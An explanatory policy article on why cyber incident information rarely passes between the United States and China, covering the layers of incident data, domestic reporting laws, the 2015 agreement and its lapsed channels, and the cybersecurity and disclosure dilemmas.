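# Why Cyber Incident Information Rarely Crosses Between the United States and China, and Whether AI Incidents Will Differ

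## What cyber incident information is and how governments share it

A cyber incident is an event that harms or breaches a computer system through crime, spying, sabotage or accident. Governments collect information about these incidents from domestic agencies and companies, and many pass some of it to other governments, because an intruder who has broken into one network has often used the same tools on others. The United States and China share almost none of this information with each other. In 2015 they promised to answer each other's requests for help and to open a hotline, but the channels they set up as a result later lapsed. In September 2026 the two governments agreed to set up a line for incidents involving artificial intelligence. Whether it works better than the earlier channels depends a good deal on why those failed.

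### Five layers of information

Lawfare (2025) described "information sharing" as an overused term. It covers very different acts, from telling a foreign counterpart that hackers caused a power cut to naming the military unit that did it. The information can be divided into five layers: a bare notice that something happened, indicators of compromise, vulnerability details, forensic findings, and attribution.

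Lakeshore Power is a fictional American electricity company. One night in March, the breakers at two of its substations open without a command from the control room, and 120,000 people lose power for 40 minutes, until engineers close the breakers by hand. By morning, the security staff know that someone has been inside the network.

Washington could send another government a bare notice that an intruder caused a power cut at a utility last night. The receiver can then put its own utilities on alert, and a rival can check whether any of its own people were involved. The notice reveals little because the power cut was already in the news, though it does confirm that the sender has ruled out a storm or a failed transformer. Reporting a near miss, an event that could have caused serious harm but failed or was stopped in time, reveals more. If the utility's staff had caught the intruder before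 the breakers opened, nobody outside would have known there was anything to report.

Two days later the staff have a list of indicators of compromise, which are technical traces that others can search for. The list contains the fingerprint of a malicious file (a short string computed from the file's contents) and the addresses of three servers from which the intruder sent commands. A utility abroad can check its own logs for them in an afternoon without knowing anything else about Lakeshore. Indicators also go out of date quickly. An intruder who gets the list can see which traces the defenders found and which they missed, and can rent new servers and alter the file.

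The attacker got in through a flaw in Lakeshore's remote-access gateway, the device engineers use to log in from home. A flaw that an attacker can use is a vulnerability, and one that the maker has not yet fixed is a zero-day. A receiver that has the details can protect every gateway of that model in its own country. It can also break into any gateway of that model elsewhere, including Lakeshore's, until the maker releases a fix and the owner installs it. Vulnerability details can be used in an attack more directly than any other incident information governments might share, which is why a 2021 Chinese rule requiring manufacturers to report flaws to the state has drawn much attention abroad.

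After six weeks, an outside firm delivers a reconstruction of the intrusion. The intruder entered in October, stole an administrator's password, spent five months mapping the network that controls the breakers, and rehearsed twice. Forensic findings like these stay useful longer than indicators because intruders change their habits more slowly than their servers. A reader can look for the same sequence of moves even where every file and address differs. But the reconstruction also reveals how Lakeshore's office network connects to its control network, how long the company keeps its logs, and what its alarms failed to detect for five months.

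Attribution is the judgement of who carried out an intrusion and who ordered it. Suppose American intelligence concludes that it was a particular unit of a foreign army. An ally that accepts this conclusion can join in a protest or in sanctions, which a list of server addresses would never justify. The accused government will ask how the Americans know. They may have tapped the unit's telephones, or broken into one of the three servers and watched, and proving the charge would expose the source. The Americans therefore face the disclosure dilemma, the choice between using intelligence by sharing it and protecting the sources and methods that produced it. The dilemma can affect the other layers too, for instance when an indicator came from the server the Americans had broken into and not from Lakeshore's own logs.

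If the company were in a Chinese province and an American agency were suspected, each layer would have the same uses and drawbacks.

### Sharing between allies and between technical teams

The fullest exchange takes place among the Five Eyes, the intelligence alliance of the United States, Britain, Canada, Australia and New Zealand. Their cyber agencies publish joint advisories, including one in May 2023 on Volt Typhoon, a group they described as sponsored by the Chinese state, which had broken into American critical infrastructure. That public document combined indicators, such as file fingerprints, with forensic findings about the commands the intruders had typed and an attribution to China. The five countries can agree on such a text because they already share much of the secret intelligence behind it, so none has to rely on the others' word. Each also thinks it unlikely that another member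 was behind the intrusion.

Smaller states can also take part. At a United Nations meeting in July 2026, Tonga's delegate described an attack on the country's health system the year before, according to an automatic transcript titled *Substantive Plenary Session of the new Global Mechanism*. Partners sent help quickly, and Tonga then made a joint public attribution with Australia and New Zealand. The delegate credited relationships that existed before the crisis.

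A simpler kind of exchange takes place between computer emergency response teams (CERTs), which handle incidents and exchange technical warnings for a country or an organisation. If one of the three servers in the Lakeshore case is in a data centre abroad, the American team can ask the team there to have it shut down, and neither has to say who rented it. At the same UN meeting, Uruguay's delegate described a network of CERTs in the Americas whose members exchange indicators and good practice. CERTs mostly send each other bare notices and indicators, and they can keep doing so between countries that would never agree about attribution.

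### Reporting to one's own government

Before a government can share anything it has to find out, and most of the networks that matter belong to someone else. American law relies largely on encouragement. The Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act of 2015 shields companies from legal liability, including under antitrust law, when they pass indicators to the federal government or to each other. Congress wrote it, as the Congressional Research Service's *The Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act of 2015* recounts, to improve the common understanding of threats. (The act shares its initials with CISA, the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency, which is a separate thing: the federal body that coordinates the defence of critical infrastructure.)

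Congress gave the sharing law a ten-year term and has since renewed it only for short periods. The law's protections lapsed after 30 September 2025. On 12 November, Congress revived them until 30 January 2026, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act Expires* (2025). The president signed a further extension on 3 February, which retroactively covered the original gap and ran to 30 September, as *Congress Reauthorizes CISA 2015 Through September* explains. A stopgap budget law then extended the protections to 11 December 2026, according to DiMolfetta's *Stopgap funding bill temporarily extends key cyber info-sharing law* (2026).

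In early December 2026, the law is in force but expires in about a week. *Business groups mount fresh campaign for long-term renewal of information sharing law* (Starks, 2026) reported that the House version of the annual defence bill contains a ten-year renewal, but the Senate version does not. Senator Rand Paul, who chairs the Senate committee in charge, will not agree to a renewal without curbs on federal pressure over online speech. Government funding also runs out on 11 December. *December deadline to avoid US government shutdown looms* (Trapnell, 2026) judged another stopgap funding bill the most likely outcome, and earlier stopgaps have extended the sharing law.

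The practical damage looks modest so far, though this judgment rests on one well-placed person's impression. Michael Daniel heads the Cyber Threat Alliance, a group of companies that exchange threat intelligence (information about attackers, their tools and their methods that helps others detect or stop them). In Roll Call's *Cyber information-sharing law stuck in Senate stalemate* (2026), he said he had not seen much change in sharing, though the uncertainty may have discouraged newcomers. He also said that CISA now sends out fewer alerts because it lacks staff and money.

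The Cyber Incident Reporting for Critical Infrastructure Act of 2022 (CIRCIA) will require companies in critical sectors to report serious incidents to CISA within 72 hours of reasonably believing that they occurred, and ransom payments within 24 hours of making them. The duty begins only when a detailed rule takes effect. CISA missed its October 2025 deadline for finishing the rule and sent it to the White House on 1 October 2026, where it was still pending on 10 November (Mascellino, 2026, *CISA Expands Incident Reporting Form While CIRCIA Mandate Waits*). Until the rule takes effect, only federal civilian agencies must report to CISA, and reporting is voluntary for everyone else. CISA's new incident form, released on 9 November, collects observed behaviour in the terms of MITRE ATT&CK, a widely used framework for describing what intruders do, so that analysts can connect incidents that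 look unrelated.

Lakeshore would therefore not currently have to report anything to CISA. It would probably have to file several reports elsewhere, though. According to Ampyx Cyber's *CIRCIA Harmonization* (2026), one incident at a utility can require reports to several federal agencies, each with its own deadline and definition of an incident.

China's system is compulsory and much faster. Its Measures on the Management of Cybersecurity Incident Reporting came into force on 1 November 2025 under the Cyberspace Administration of China, the national internet regulator. They sort incidents into four levels, and the duty to report begins at the second lowest, "relatively major". Mayer Brown's *China's Cybersecurity Incident Reporting Measures Come into Effect* (2025) puts the threshold for critical infrastructure at a 30-minute interruption of its main functions. For ordinary companies, one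 trigger is a loss of electricity or another essential service that affects more than 100,000 people, according to Zhong Lun's *China's New Cybersecurity Incident Reporting Rules*.

If Lakeshore were in China, its incident would meet either threshold. As a critical infrastructure operator, it would have one hour to report to its supervising department and the police, while an ordinary company would have four hours to report to the provincial regulator. If its whole operation had stopped for an hour, the incident would have counted as "major", and the department would have had 30 minutes to pass the report to the national regulator and the national police.

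A Chinese report must cover much the same layers. *National Cybersecurity Incident Reporting Administrative Procedures*, in CBL Translations' English version, first lists the organisation, the system, the time, the place and the harm. It then lists preliminary causes and leads for investigators, including possible attackers, attack paths and the vulnerabilities exploited. A company that cannot yet establish the later items may file the first ones alone and add the rest afterwards. This translation gives 24 hours for the additions, while Mayer Brown's reading says "promptly". The company must then submit a full analysis of causes and lessons within 30 days of closing the incident. Companies that conceal an incident with serious consequences face heavier penalties, while those that took proper precautions and reported on time may avoid penalties entirely.

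Under the written rules, the Chinese government should learn more about incidents, and sooner, than the American government does, though Chinese companies may not fully comply. Both governments still hold plenty of incident information, so a shortage of it cannot explain why they rarely share it with each other. Both built their systems to collect information at home. None of the 14 sections of the Chinese measures provides for passing a report to a foreign state, and the American sharing law excludes foreign powers from the bodies whose exchanges it protects. According to Zhong Lun, an engineer at China's national CERT justified the measures when they came out by citing persistent attacks on key Chinese institutions by advanced hacking groups. American officials defend their own reporting rules in nearly the same words.

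### What exists between Washington and Beijing

Besides the lapsed channels of 2015 and the new AI line, the two governments can also turn to the United Nations, which runs a global directory of diplomats and technical officials whom other states can contact in a cyber emergency. *Confidence-building measures* (Dominioni, 2026) traces the idea to UN expert reports of 2013 and 2015. States agreed to establish the directory in 2022 but postponed deciding how it would operate, amid worries about sovereignty and misuse. Dominioni cites China and the United States among the states that spoke in that debate. When the directory launched on 9 May 2024, 92 states had named contacts, a little under half of the UN's membership.

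The directory has a limited role. The UN secretariat sends contacts a "ping", an email that they should acknowledge within 24 hours, and in March 2025 it helped to run a first simulation exercise. States raised concerns about adding a platform for real-time information sharing or a way of settling disputes, and some objected to any use of the directory for political judgements on another state's conduct. The directory therefore excludes attribution by design. States don't have to send anything through it, but they could use it for bare notices and requests for help, and for indicators if both sides wished.

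Delegates acknowledged this gap at the July 2026 meeting. Argentina's delegate said that success depends on states having the confidence to use the directory when it counts, not only on periodic connection tests. Vanuatu's delegate argued that confidence comes from certainty about what happens when someone uses a channel, not from adding more channels. EU Cyber Direct's *The permanent turn of the UN Global Mechanism on ICT security* observes that the permanent UN body that took over the directory in 2026 also inherited the divisions that had shaped two decades of negotiation.

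Officials in Washington and Beijing rarely call each other about cyber incidents, even when they have the telephone numbers, and there are three main explanations. The first is spying. Each state breaks into the other's networks, so a government that shares what it found may be telling the intruder what it knows. The second is disputed attribution. The two sides cannot agree on who did what, so a request for help comes across as an accusation. The third is politics and bureaucracy. On this view, useful exchange is possible, but leaders cut the channels when relations sour, and the agencies on either side have little reason to maintain them.

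## The 2015 Obama–Xi agreement and how its channels lapsed

The United States and China set up a cyber working group in April 2013, and it lasted 13 months. Christopher Painter, the State Department's coordinator for cyber issues, and Dai Bing of the Chinese foreign ministry led it. Its purpose, according to the BBC's *US-China cyber security working group meets*, was to speed up action to prevent hacking. The group first met on 8 July 2013. The month before, Edward Snowden, a former American intelligence contractor, had told a Hong Kong newspaper that the US National Security Agency was behind over 61,000 hacking operations worldwide, many of them aimed at Hong Kong and the Chinese mainland.

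The first meeting was mostly used to plan further meetings. Both sides called the group their main platform for cyber talks and intended to meet again by the end of the year, according to the U.S. State Department's *U.S.-China Strategic and Economic Dialogue Outcomes of the Strategic Track* (2013). The two national CERTs were to hold their own consultations, and an older police liaison group made cybercrime one of its priorities for the coming year.

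On 19 May 2014 the US Justice Department announced charges against five Chinese military officers for hacking six American organisations in the nuclear power, metals and solar industries. *U.S.–China Cyber Agreement* (Rollins, Lawrence and colleagues, 2015), a briefing for Congress, reports that the attorney general called them the first charges ever brought against a state actor for this type of hacking. The officers were accused of commercial espionage, the state-backed theft of business secrets to help companies compete. American officials considered this illegitimate, but regarded spying for national security as something every state does.

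Beijing responded within a day. In the Chinese Ministry of Foreign Affairs' *China Reacts Strongly to US Announcement of Indictment Against Chinese Personnel* (2014), the spokesman Qin Gang called the charges fabricated and denied that the Chinese government or military had ever stolen trade secrets. He accused the United States of large-scale cyber theft and surveillance. He also announced that China was suspending the working group, citing an American "lack of sincerity", but did not mention the CERTs or the police. A month later, according to the Council on Foreign Relations, Vice Foreign Minister Li Baodong rejected the American distinction between two kinds of spying as a double standard.

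A year after the suspension there was still no replacement. Senior officials from both countries ended their annual Strategic and Economic Dialogue in June 2015 with 127 listed outcomes. Segal noted in *Was There Progress on Cyber at the U.S.-China Strategic and Economic Dialogue?* (2015) that none was a cyber agreement. That month the Office of Personnel Management (OPM), which keeps the American government's staff records, disclosed that intruders had broken into its systems. The intruders reached the personal information of 22.1 million people, according to the Washington Examiner's *China says it arrested hackers suspected of OPM breach*.

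In April 2015, President Obama signed an order that allowed the Treasury to freeze the American assets of anyone responsible for certain serious cyber attacks, including large thefts of trade secrets. At the end of August, Fortune (2015) relayed a Washington Post report that his administration was debating "unprecedented" sanctions on Chinese companies and individuals, and might decide within two weeks. President Xi Jinping was due in Washington the following month for his first state visit. The planned sanctions covered only commercial espionage. They excluded the OPM breach because officials regarded it as traditional intelligence work, according to TechCentral.ie's *US readies sanctions against China for cyber spying* (2015).

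On 16 September Obama called the theft of trade secrets "an act of aggression that has to stop". Nine days later he and Xi had an agreement. Rollins and colleagues found that by mid-October the Treasury had not used the sanctions order against anyone. The timing suggests that the threat of sanctions helped bring about the agreement.

### What the two presidents agreed

The agreement takes up a few paragraphs in a long list of results from the visit, between military relations and law enforcement in the American version. Each government published its own list: the White House's *President Xi Jinping’s State Visit to the United States* (2015) and the Chinese Ministry of Foreign Affairs' *Outcome list of President Xi Jinping's state visit to the United States* (2015). The cyber paragraphs match almost word for word. Three weeks later neither side had released anything more detailed, according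 to Conventus Law (2015). There were four commitments:

1. Under the assistance clause, the two governments agreed that "timely responses should be provided to requests for information and assistance" about malicious cyber activity. They would also cooperate with requests to investigate cybercrimes, collect electronic evidence and curb malicious activity coming from their own territory, and would keep each other informed of the results.
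2. Under the theft pledge, neither government would "conduct or knowingly support" the theft of intellectual property by cyber means in order to give companies a competitive advantage.
3. They would work together on norms for how states should behave in cyberspace, and would create a group of senior experts to discuss them.
4. They would hold a high-level joint dialogue on cybercrime, first by the end of 2015 and then twice a year. The dialogue would review how quickly and how well each side had answered the other's requests, and it would include a hotline.

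The theft pledge received most of the attention. It depends on intent, so it leaves each government free to steal a company's secrets for reasons of national security. Rollins and colleagues read it as China apparently accepting, for the first time, the distinction that Li Baodong had rejected 15 months earlier. The economic part of the Chinese list repeats the pledge in a weaker form, with "should not" in place of "will not".

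The assistance clause matters more for sharing incident information. Suppose the break-in at Lakeshore Power, the fictional utility, had happened in 2016, and one of the intruder's three servers was in a Shanghai data centre. The FBI could have asked the Chinese police to copy the server's records and disconnect it, and the agreement would have committed China to a timely response.

That response could have been a refusal, because each side promised to cooperate only in a manner consistent with its own laws and international obligations, and either could have cited a secrecy law. If the Chinese police had investigated, they would have reported the results "as appropriate", and Beijing would have decided what that meant. The text does not define "timely". The clause also applies only when one government makes a request. Neither government promised to notify the other unprompted, so if Chinese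 engineers had found the same intruder in a Chinese power grid first, Beijing would have had no duty to warn anyone abroad.

The American co-chairs of the new dialogue read the clause broadly. In the U.S. Department of Justice's *Joint Statement by Attorney General Loretta E. Lynch*, Lynch and Jeh Johnson, the secretary of homeland security, described a commitment to more police communication about malicious activity, "including breaches of sensitive information". That phrase, which is not in the shared text, fits the OPM breach. The theft pledge did not cover that breach, and the Americans probably wanted the assistance clause to cover it. Lynch and Johnson also said they had told the Chinese government that "their words must be matched by actions".

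Under the September text, officials would use the hotline to escalate issues that arose while they were responding to requests, a narrower purpose than its name suggests. Lynch and Johnson likewise described it as a line for urgent issues or difficulties that the two sides had not resolved in other ways. In the Lakeshore case, the FBI would have sent its request through ordinary police channels first, and a senior official would have used the hotline only if the request stalled.

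### Three dialogues and a hotline

The first dialogue took place in Washington on 1 December 2015. Lynch and Johnson chaired it with Guo Shengkun, a state councillor whom later documents also list as minister of public security, the head of China's national police. The U.S. Department of Justice's *First U.S.-China High-Level Joint Dialogue on Cybercrime and Related Issues* (2015) lists American participants from the State Department, the National Security Council and the intelligence agencies. The Chinese delegation came from seven bodies, including the police, the foreign ministry, the internet regulator and the Ministry of State Security, China's civilian intelligence service.

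The list includes no one from the Chinese military, although the officers charged in 2014 belonged to it. Rollins and colleagues had already reported that some observers worried the agreement might not reflect the military's intentions.

The ministers approved guidelines on what a request for help should contain and how soon the other side should answer. These partly clarified the word "timely", though the published summary gives no deadline. The ministers also planned an exercise for the spring and agreed to settle the hotline's scope and procedures before the next meeting. Chen (2015) reported in *Consensus reached on cybercrime* that the hotline would connect officials up to the level of ministers and vice-ministers. Specialists in incident response and network protection from the two countries were to meet separately two days later.

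The two governments held the tabletop exercise, in which officials talk through an invented incident to learn who on the other side has the authority to do what, in April 2016. Both described it as informative and effective, according to the U.S. Department of Justice's summary of that June's dialogue, *Second U.S.-China Cybercrime and Related Issues High Level Joint Dialogue* (2016). Guo chaired the June dialogue again. On the American side, Suzanne Spaulding, an undersecretary of homeland security, replaced the two cabinet members, The Diplomat (2016) reported.

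The June meeting came closest to a plan for regular exchange of technical information. The two sides decided to routinely share threat information, including malicious software samples and analysis reports on them. They also decided to hold a workshop on legal assistance requests (formal requests for evidence in criminal cases) and acknowledged that the work needed more staff. Police cooperation would cover commercial theft of intellectual property, child abuse images, terrorist use of the internet, online gun sales, and email scams in which a fraudster impersonates a business contact. The two sides agreed on a work plan for the hotline and planned to test the hotline before September.

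The hotline had started by the third dialogue, held in Washington on 7 December 2016, more than 14 months after the presidents agreed to it and six weeks before the Obama administration left office. The U.S. Department of Justice's *Third U.S.-China High-Level Joint Dialogue on Cybercrime and Related Issues* (2016) records that both sides would "continue to use" the line and routinely review its use, but it does not mention any particular call.

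Guo said the dialogue had brought "tangible results", according to CRI English's *China, US urge maintenance of bilateral dialogue mechanism to combat cybercrime* (2016). There is some evidence for this. The two governments held three dialogues, an exercise, and two seminars, one on network protection in August and one on terrorist use of technology in November. They also kept a joint "Status Report" on their cybercrime cases.

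The documents give less evidence that the two sides actually exchanged information. In June they had "decided" to share threat information regularly. In December they proposed to "engage in regular reciprocal sharing" of malicious addresses and software samples, and to write procedures for it. They probably would not have proposed this again if the exchange had been running smoothly since June. The December results do not mention the second tabletop exercise, which the two sides had planned to hold before that meeting. The ministers also recommended holding the dialogue once a year, although the presidents had promised two meetings a year. All of these summaries are joint press releases, and both governments had good reason to present the work favorably.

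Neither government appears to have published how many requests it sent, received or answered, so outsiders cannot judge how well the assistance clause worked. A fair judgment would also require knowing how long each request took and whether the answers were useful. Officials on both sides probably have much of this information, since they set up the "Status Report" to evaluate their cooperation on cases.

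### The arrests China reported

The best-known result of the effort, a set of arrests, came before the agreement. In October 2015 the Washington Post reported that China had quietly detained a handful of hackers at the request of the United States shortly before Xi's visit. Krebs on Security pointed out that Beijing had arrested hackers under American pressure before. The arrests therefore show that China would sometimes act on an American request when it had a strong reason to, such as the threat of sanctions in September 2015, but not that the agreement's assistance clause worked.

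In December, Xinhua, the Chinese state news agency, reported that the first dialogue had discussed the OPM breach and that an investigation had found it to be a criminal case, not a state-sponsored attack. Beijing Review's *China, U.S. Agreed on Fighting Cybercrimes* (2015) gave the same account. The Washington Post then reported that China had connected some of the September arrests to the breach. *China Claims OPM Hack was "Criminal"; Arrests Hackers It Says were Responsible* (Poplin, 2015) presents the two reports together.

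American officials could not confirm that the detained people were involved in the OPM breach. One told the Post that China had a history of arresting people for things they had not done. The Americans had suspected the Ministry of State Security, which took part in the dialogue, from the start. Some officials thought the intruders might have been contractors for the ministry who acted on their own, knowing it would want the data. If they were right, China's description of the case as criminal and the American suspicion of espionage could both be partly true.

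China could have settled much of this by publishing details. In The Christian Science Monitor's *Experts question China's promise to curb cybercrime*, Martin Libicki of the RAND Corporation, a research institute, suggested a name, a date or a trial. Adam Segal of the Council on Foreign Relations saw no particular reason to take the Chinese at their word. China might have had ordinary reasons for keeping the case quiet, such as a risk that a trial would reveal how its own intelligence service hires people. But an unnamed suspect does little to help an investigator learn how the intruders got in and where the data went. Judging by the public evidence, the most prominent case in the dialogue gave the Americans a conclusion they could not check.

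### From the 2017 dialogue to the 2022 suspension

Presidents Trump and Xi replaced the existing channels with four new dialogues when they first met, at Mar-a-Lago in April 2017. One was the Law Enforcement and Cybersecurity Dialogue, which USITO's *First U.S.-China Law Enforcement and Cybersecurity Dialogue Held* described as a continuation and expansion of the 2015 dialogue. It met on 4 October 2017, with Guo again chairing for China, opposite Attorney General Jeff Sessions and Elaine Duke, the acting secretary of homeland security.

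On paper, all the earlier commitments survived. According to the U.S. Department of Justice's *First U.S.-China Law Enforcement and Cybersecurity Dialogue* (2017), the two sides reaffirmed the assistance clause and the theft pledge, and declared that everything agreed at the three earlier dialogues remained valid. They also kept the hotline, now described more broadly as a line for urgent problems connected with significant cybersecurity incidents. That is closer to what most people would expect of a hotline than the 2015 wording about stuck requests.

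But cyber was now one of four subjects, alongside the return of people the United States wanted to deport, drug trafficking (fentanyl in particular), and fugitives. The summary ends with the hope that "actual progress" on all four would make another dialogue possible in 2018, so a dispute over deportations could delay a meeting on hacking.

No second round appears in the public record. In 2018, after American trade officials had accused China of continued cyber theft, there was talk of an offer of new cyber negotiations, but Inside Cybersecurity reported that the State Department would not specifically confirm it. According to the South China Morning Post's *Is China violating anti-hacking agreement with the US?*, Rob Joyce of the National Security Agency said he thought China was violating the 2015 agreement, but that the number of attacks had dropped.

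The police and legal channels survived, at least formally, until August 2022. That month Nancy Pelosi, the speaker of the US House of Representatives, visited Taiwan, which China claims as its territory. *The Ministry of Foreign Affairs Announces Countermeasures* (2022), a Chinese government statement, lists eight steps that Beijing took in response. China cancelled three sets of military talks and suspended cooperation on legal assistance in criminal matters, transnational crime, drugs, the return of illegal immigrants, and climate change.

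The ministry did not mention cyber incidents or the hotline. Even so, the suspension ended much of the cooperation that remained under the assistance clause. Prosecutors use legal assistance to obtain foreign evidence that a court will accept. In the Lakeshore case, American investigators who traced the intruder to the Shanghai server in late 2022 would have had no working way to obtain its records through the Chinese courts or police. A technical team could still have asked its Chinese counterpart to shut the server down.

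### What is open in 2026

Public evidence does not show whether an official cyber dialogue or the 2015 hotline operates today. The two governments said in 2017 that they would keep the hotline, and neither seems to have announced its closure or mentioned using it recently. Even if the line is still connected, the officials who knew the procedures may have moved to other jobs.

American and Chinese cyber officials have met at least once since 2022. In December 2024 Nathaniel Fick, the American ambassador for cyberspace, led a delegation to Geneva for half a day of secret talks with Wang Lei, a cyber official at the Chinese foreign ministry, according to SOFX's *China Hints at Role in US Cyberattacks During Secret Meeting* (2025). They discussed intrusions into American infrastructure, including the Volt Typhoon campaign, according to SecurityWeek's *China Admitted to Volt Typhoon Cyberattacks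 on US Critical Infrastructure*. Fick's team included people from the Pentagon, but that same month an American defence official said that the two militaries were not holding the discussions they needed about risks in cyberspace, according to Defense One's *US military needs to talk to China on space, cyber issues* (2024). The Geneva meeting took place in the last weeks of the Biden administration, and nothing public suggests that it became a regular event.

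Police cooperation has partly recovered. In July 2026 China's Ministry of Public Security reported joint drug cases with the United States, exchanges of fugitives, and a raid on online fraud operations in Dubai in which Chinese, American and Emirati police caught 276 suspects. Xinhua's *China-U.S. law enforcement cooperation yields tangible results* (2026) also quoted a promise to improve the sharing of leads. These activities overlap with several that Beijing suspended in 2022, but none involves computer intrusions, and it is unclear whether China has formally restored legal assistance in criminal matters. In August the foreign ministry said it was open to more contact with American law enforcement, "in the spirit of equality, respect and mutual benefit", according to Xinhua's *China open to enhancing dialogue with U.S. law enforcement authorities* (2026).

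In October 2026, the US Justice Department announced that it had seized seven internet domains which, it said, helped Chinese hackers scan and break into critical infrastructure. China Daily's *China urges US to build stable cyberspace relations* (2026) reported the seizure and China's rejection of the accusation. According to Xinhua's *China urges U.S. to build relationship characterized by peace, stability, mutual respect* (2026), foreign ministry spokeswoman Mao Ning objected to "double standards and political manipulation" and called for "equal-footed dialogue". The assistance clause was meant for malicious activity of this kind, but neither Chinese report mentions the 2015 commitments in its account of the public exchange.

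Beijing has agreed to such talks with at least one government that accuses it of hacking. By January 2026, British and Chinese security officials had set up a forum on cyberattacks after a series of British accusations. Its aims include private discussion and preventing escalation, according to people cited in Bloomberg's *UK and China Set Up Forum on Cyberattacks to Lower Tensions* (2026). Britain belongs to the Five Eyes, so its close intelligence ties with Washington evidently did not stop Beijing from agreeing to the forum.

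### Each government's account of the lapse

China has twice announced that it was stopping cooperation, and it gave a reason each time. In 2014 it cited the indictment. Beijing argues that Washington had agreed to discuss hacking in private, then brought charges in public while US agencies were breaking into Chinese networks on the scale Snowden had described. On this view, a government cannot expect a partner to hand over evidence if it treats that partner as a defendant.

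China broke off this cooperation in 2022 over Nancy Pelosi's visit to Taiwan. Huang Jin, deputy head of the China Law Society, told China Daily that such cooperation rests on memorandums and the will of both sides, and that the visit had undermined its basis. He also said that no international treaties or agreements were involved, which is hard to reconcile with the June 2016 summary, where both governments referred to a Mutual Legal Assistance Agreement. His larger point about the visit is more convincing, because China regards Taiwan as a matter of sovereignty, and few governments would keep doing favours for a state they believed was challenging their sovereignty. Still, the visit had nothing to do with whether a server in Shanghai is attacking a power company, and the 2022 decision shows how readily Beijing will give up cooperation on such attacks over a dispute about Taiwan.

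The American government does not appear to have publicly explained why the dialogue stopped, but its earlier statements suggest what the explanation would be. In 2015, Lynch and Johnson presented the dialogue as a way to ensure that both sides kept their commitments, and according to the 2017 summary, the next meeting would depend on progress. If China did not keep its commitments, American officials would have had little reason to send cabinet members to another meeting. They could also argue that regular meetings without results would help Beijing, which could cite the dialogue as proof of good faith while the hacking continued. This account is hard to verify because it depends on how China answered American requests, which neither government has made public.

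Neither account explains well why no meeting took place in 2018. Neither government had announced that the dialogue was suspended or had failed. According to *Don’t Blink*, from the Washington research institute CSIS, most of the more than 90 channels between the two governments went dormant during Trump's first term. CSIS did not single out the cyber dialogue, but if it lapsed as part of this wider pattern, its own performance may have had little to do with its end.

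## The view that spying makes sharing self-defeating

In 2015 and 2016, American and Chinese officials promised to help each other investigate network break-ins while their governments were breaking into each other's networks. The spying explanation doesn't require anyone to have acted in bad faith. A report about an intrusion is useful to a partner but often more useful to the intruder, and between the United States and China these may be the same government.

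An intruder could learn a lot from the FBI's request about the Shanghai server in the Lakeshore case. If a criminal gang rented the server, the Chinese police can disconnect it, and both countries benefit. But if a contractor for the Ministry of State Security rented it, the ministry might well see the request, because it took part in the dialogue. The ministry knows that its contractor used three servers and got in through the remote-access gateway. If the request mentions only one server, the ministry could infer that the other two are still safe. If the request leaves out the gateway, the ministry could infer that Lakeshore has not found that vulnerability. And if the FBI describes the case as ordinary crime, the ministry could infer that the FBI does not suspect a state operation. The FBI could omit details to mislead the ministry, but this would also mislead the Chinese police, whose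 help it wants.

A Chinese engineer who finds an intruder in a provincial power grid has the same reasons to keep quiet. The intruder may work for the National Security Agency (NSA), and a warning to American officials could reach the people the engineer is trying to keep out.

### Why defenders break in too

In international relations, a "security dilemma" is a situation in which one state's efforts to protect itself frighten other states, which then feel they must respond. A roundtable published by the International Security Studies Forum (ISSF) traces the idea to John Herz in the 1950s and Robert Jervis in the 1970s. Buchanan's *The Cybersecurity Dilemma* (2017) applied it to hacking.

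Buchanan argues that a state that wants to be able to damage a rival's network in a crisis has to get in long beforehand. It must map the system, write code that fits it, and sometimes test the code on a replica. A state that only wants to defend itself also has reason to break in, because an attacker's computers are a good place to learn what the attacker is planning. A victim who discovers an intruder can't easily tell which purpose the intruder has, and that purpose can change. The attackers who wiped computers at Sony and the oil company Aramco, he says, needed no more access than a defensive intruder would.

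One of the best-documented defensive intrusions is an American operation against China, which Buchanan describes using an NSA document leaked by Edward Snowden. The agency's network defenders wanted to know more about a group of Chinese hackers they had code-named BYZANTINE CANDOR, so they asked the NSA's own hacking unit for help. The unit first broke into the machines the group used to relay its traffic and monitored them. It then got into five of the computers the group used to launch its operations and found the source code of the group's tools, including new ones, and information about future targets, such as biographies of senior White House officials. The defenders could feed what they learned into automated systems that block attacks.

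The American side saw this as protection. In an interview with Sebenius (2017), Buchanan wondered what the Chinese would have thought if they had found the intruders. They would have seen a foreign spy agency inside their hacking unit's machines and had little reason to believe it was only there to watch. Spy satellites let a state observe an army from outside, as a review of the book in Lawfare points out, but observing a hacking unit usually requires breaking in.

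The NSA could watch from inside those five computers only as long as the Chinese group didn't know about it. If the Americans had given Beijing an indicator from that source, the group could have tried to work out how the NSA got it. Michael Daniel, then President Obama's cyber coordinator, explained why governments guard such knowledge so closely: "If you know much about it, [cyber is] very easy to defend against".

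Buchanan's evidence comes mostly from leaked American files, so it shows much less about how often China hacks for defence. He suggests that the United States needs such hacking less than other countries do, because it can collect so much traffic from the internet's main routes. If he is right, China may have a stronger defensive motive to hack than the United States does.

### The disclosure dilemma

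In *Secrets in Global Governance*, the political scientists Carnegie and Carson explain when the disclosure dilemma arises. A government that reveals what it knows about another's misconduct may gain by proving the charge or clearing its own name. They call this the incrimination benefit. It may also lose, because others change their behaviour once they know what it can see. They call this the adaptation cost. A government faces the dilemma only when both are present, since it would stay silent without the benefit and disclose what it knows without the cost.

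A state that adapts to a disclosure can destroy the evidence. During the wars in the former Yugoslavia, Germany released drone photographs that alerted Serbian leaders, who were then able to go back to the killing fields and destroy the mass graves. The United States gained a great deal by publishing its photographs of Soviet missiles during the Cuban missile crisis, but the disclosure also had a downside. In a 1963 memo quoted by Carnegie and Carson, the CIA warned that the Soviets would now know "exactly what mistakes to avoid in the future".

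Carnegie and Carson find two problems with the obvious solution, which is to share the conclusion and remove the details. The details are often what the receiver can use. Without them, the receiver also cannot judge whether the sender is telling the truth, which matters because the sender usually has a stake in the conclusion. China's account of the OPM breach, which blamed unnamed criminals, had both problems.

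Their solution is a trusted international body that receives the secret evidence, checks it and publishes only its conclusions. The war crimes tribunal for the former Yugoslavia obtained American intelligence this way, after setting up procedures to protect what governments gave it. *The Disclosure Dilemma* (Carnegie and Carson, 2019) found that when the International Atomic Energy Agency became better at protecting intelligence, its members shared more of it and the number of undeclared nuclear facilities fell.

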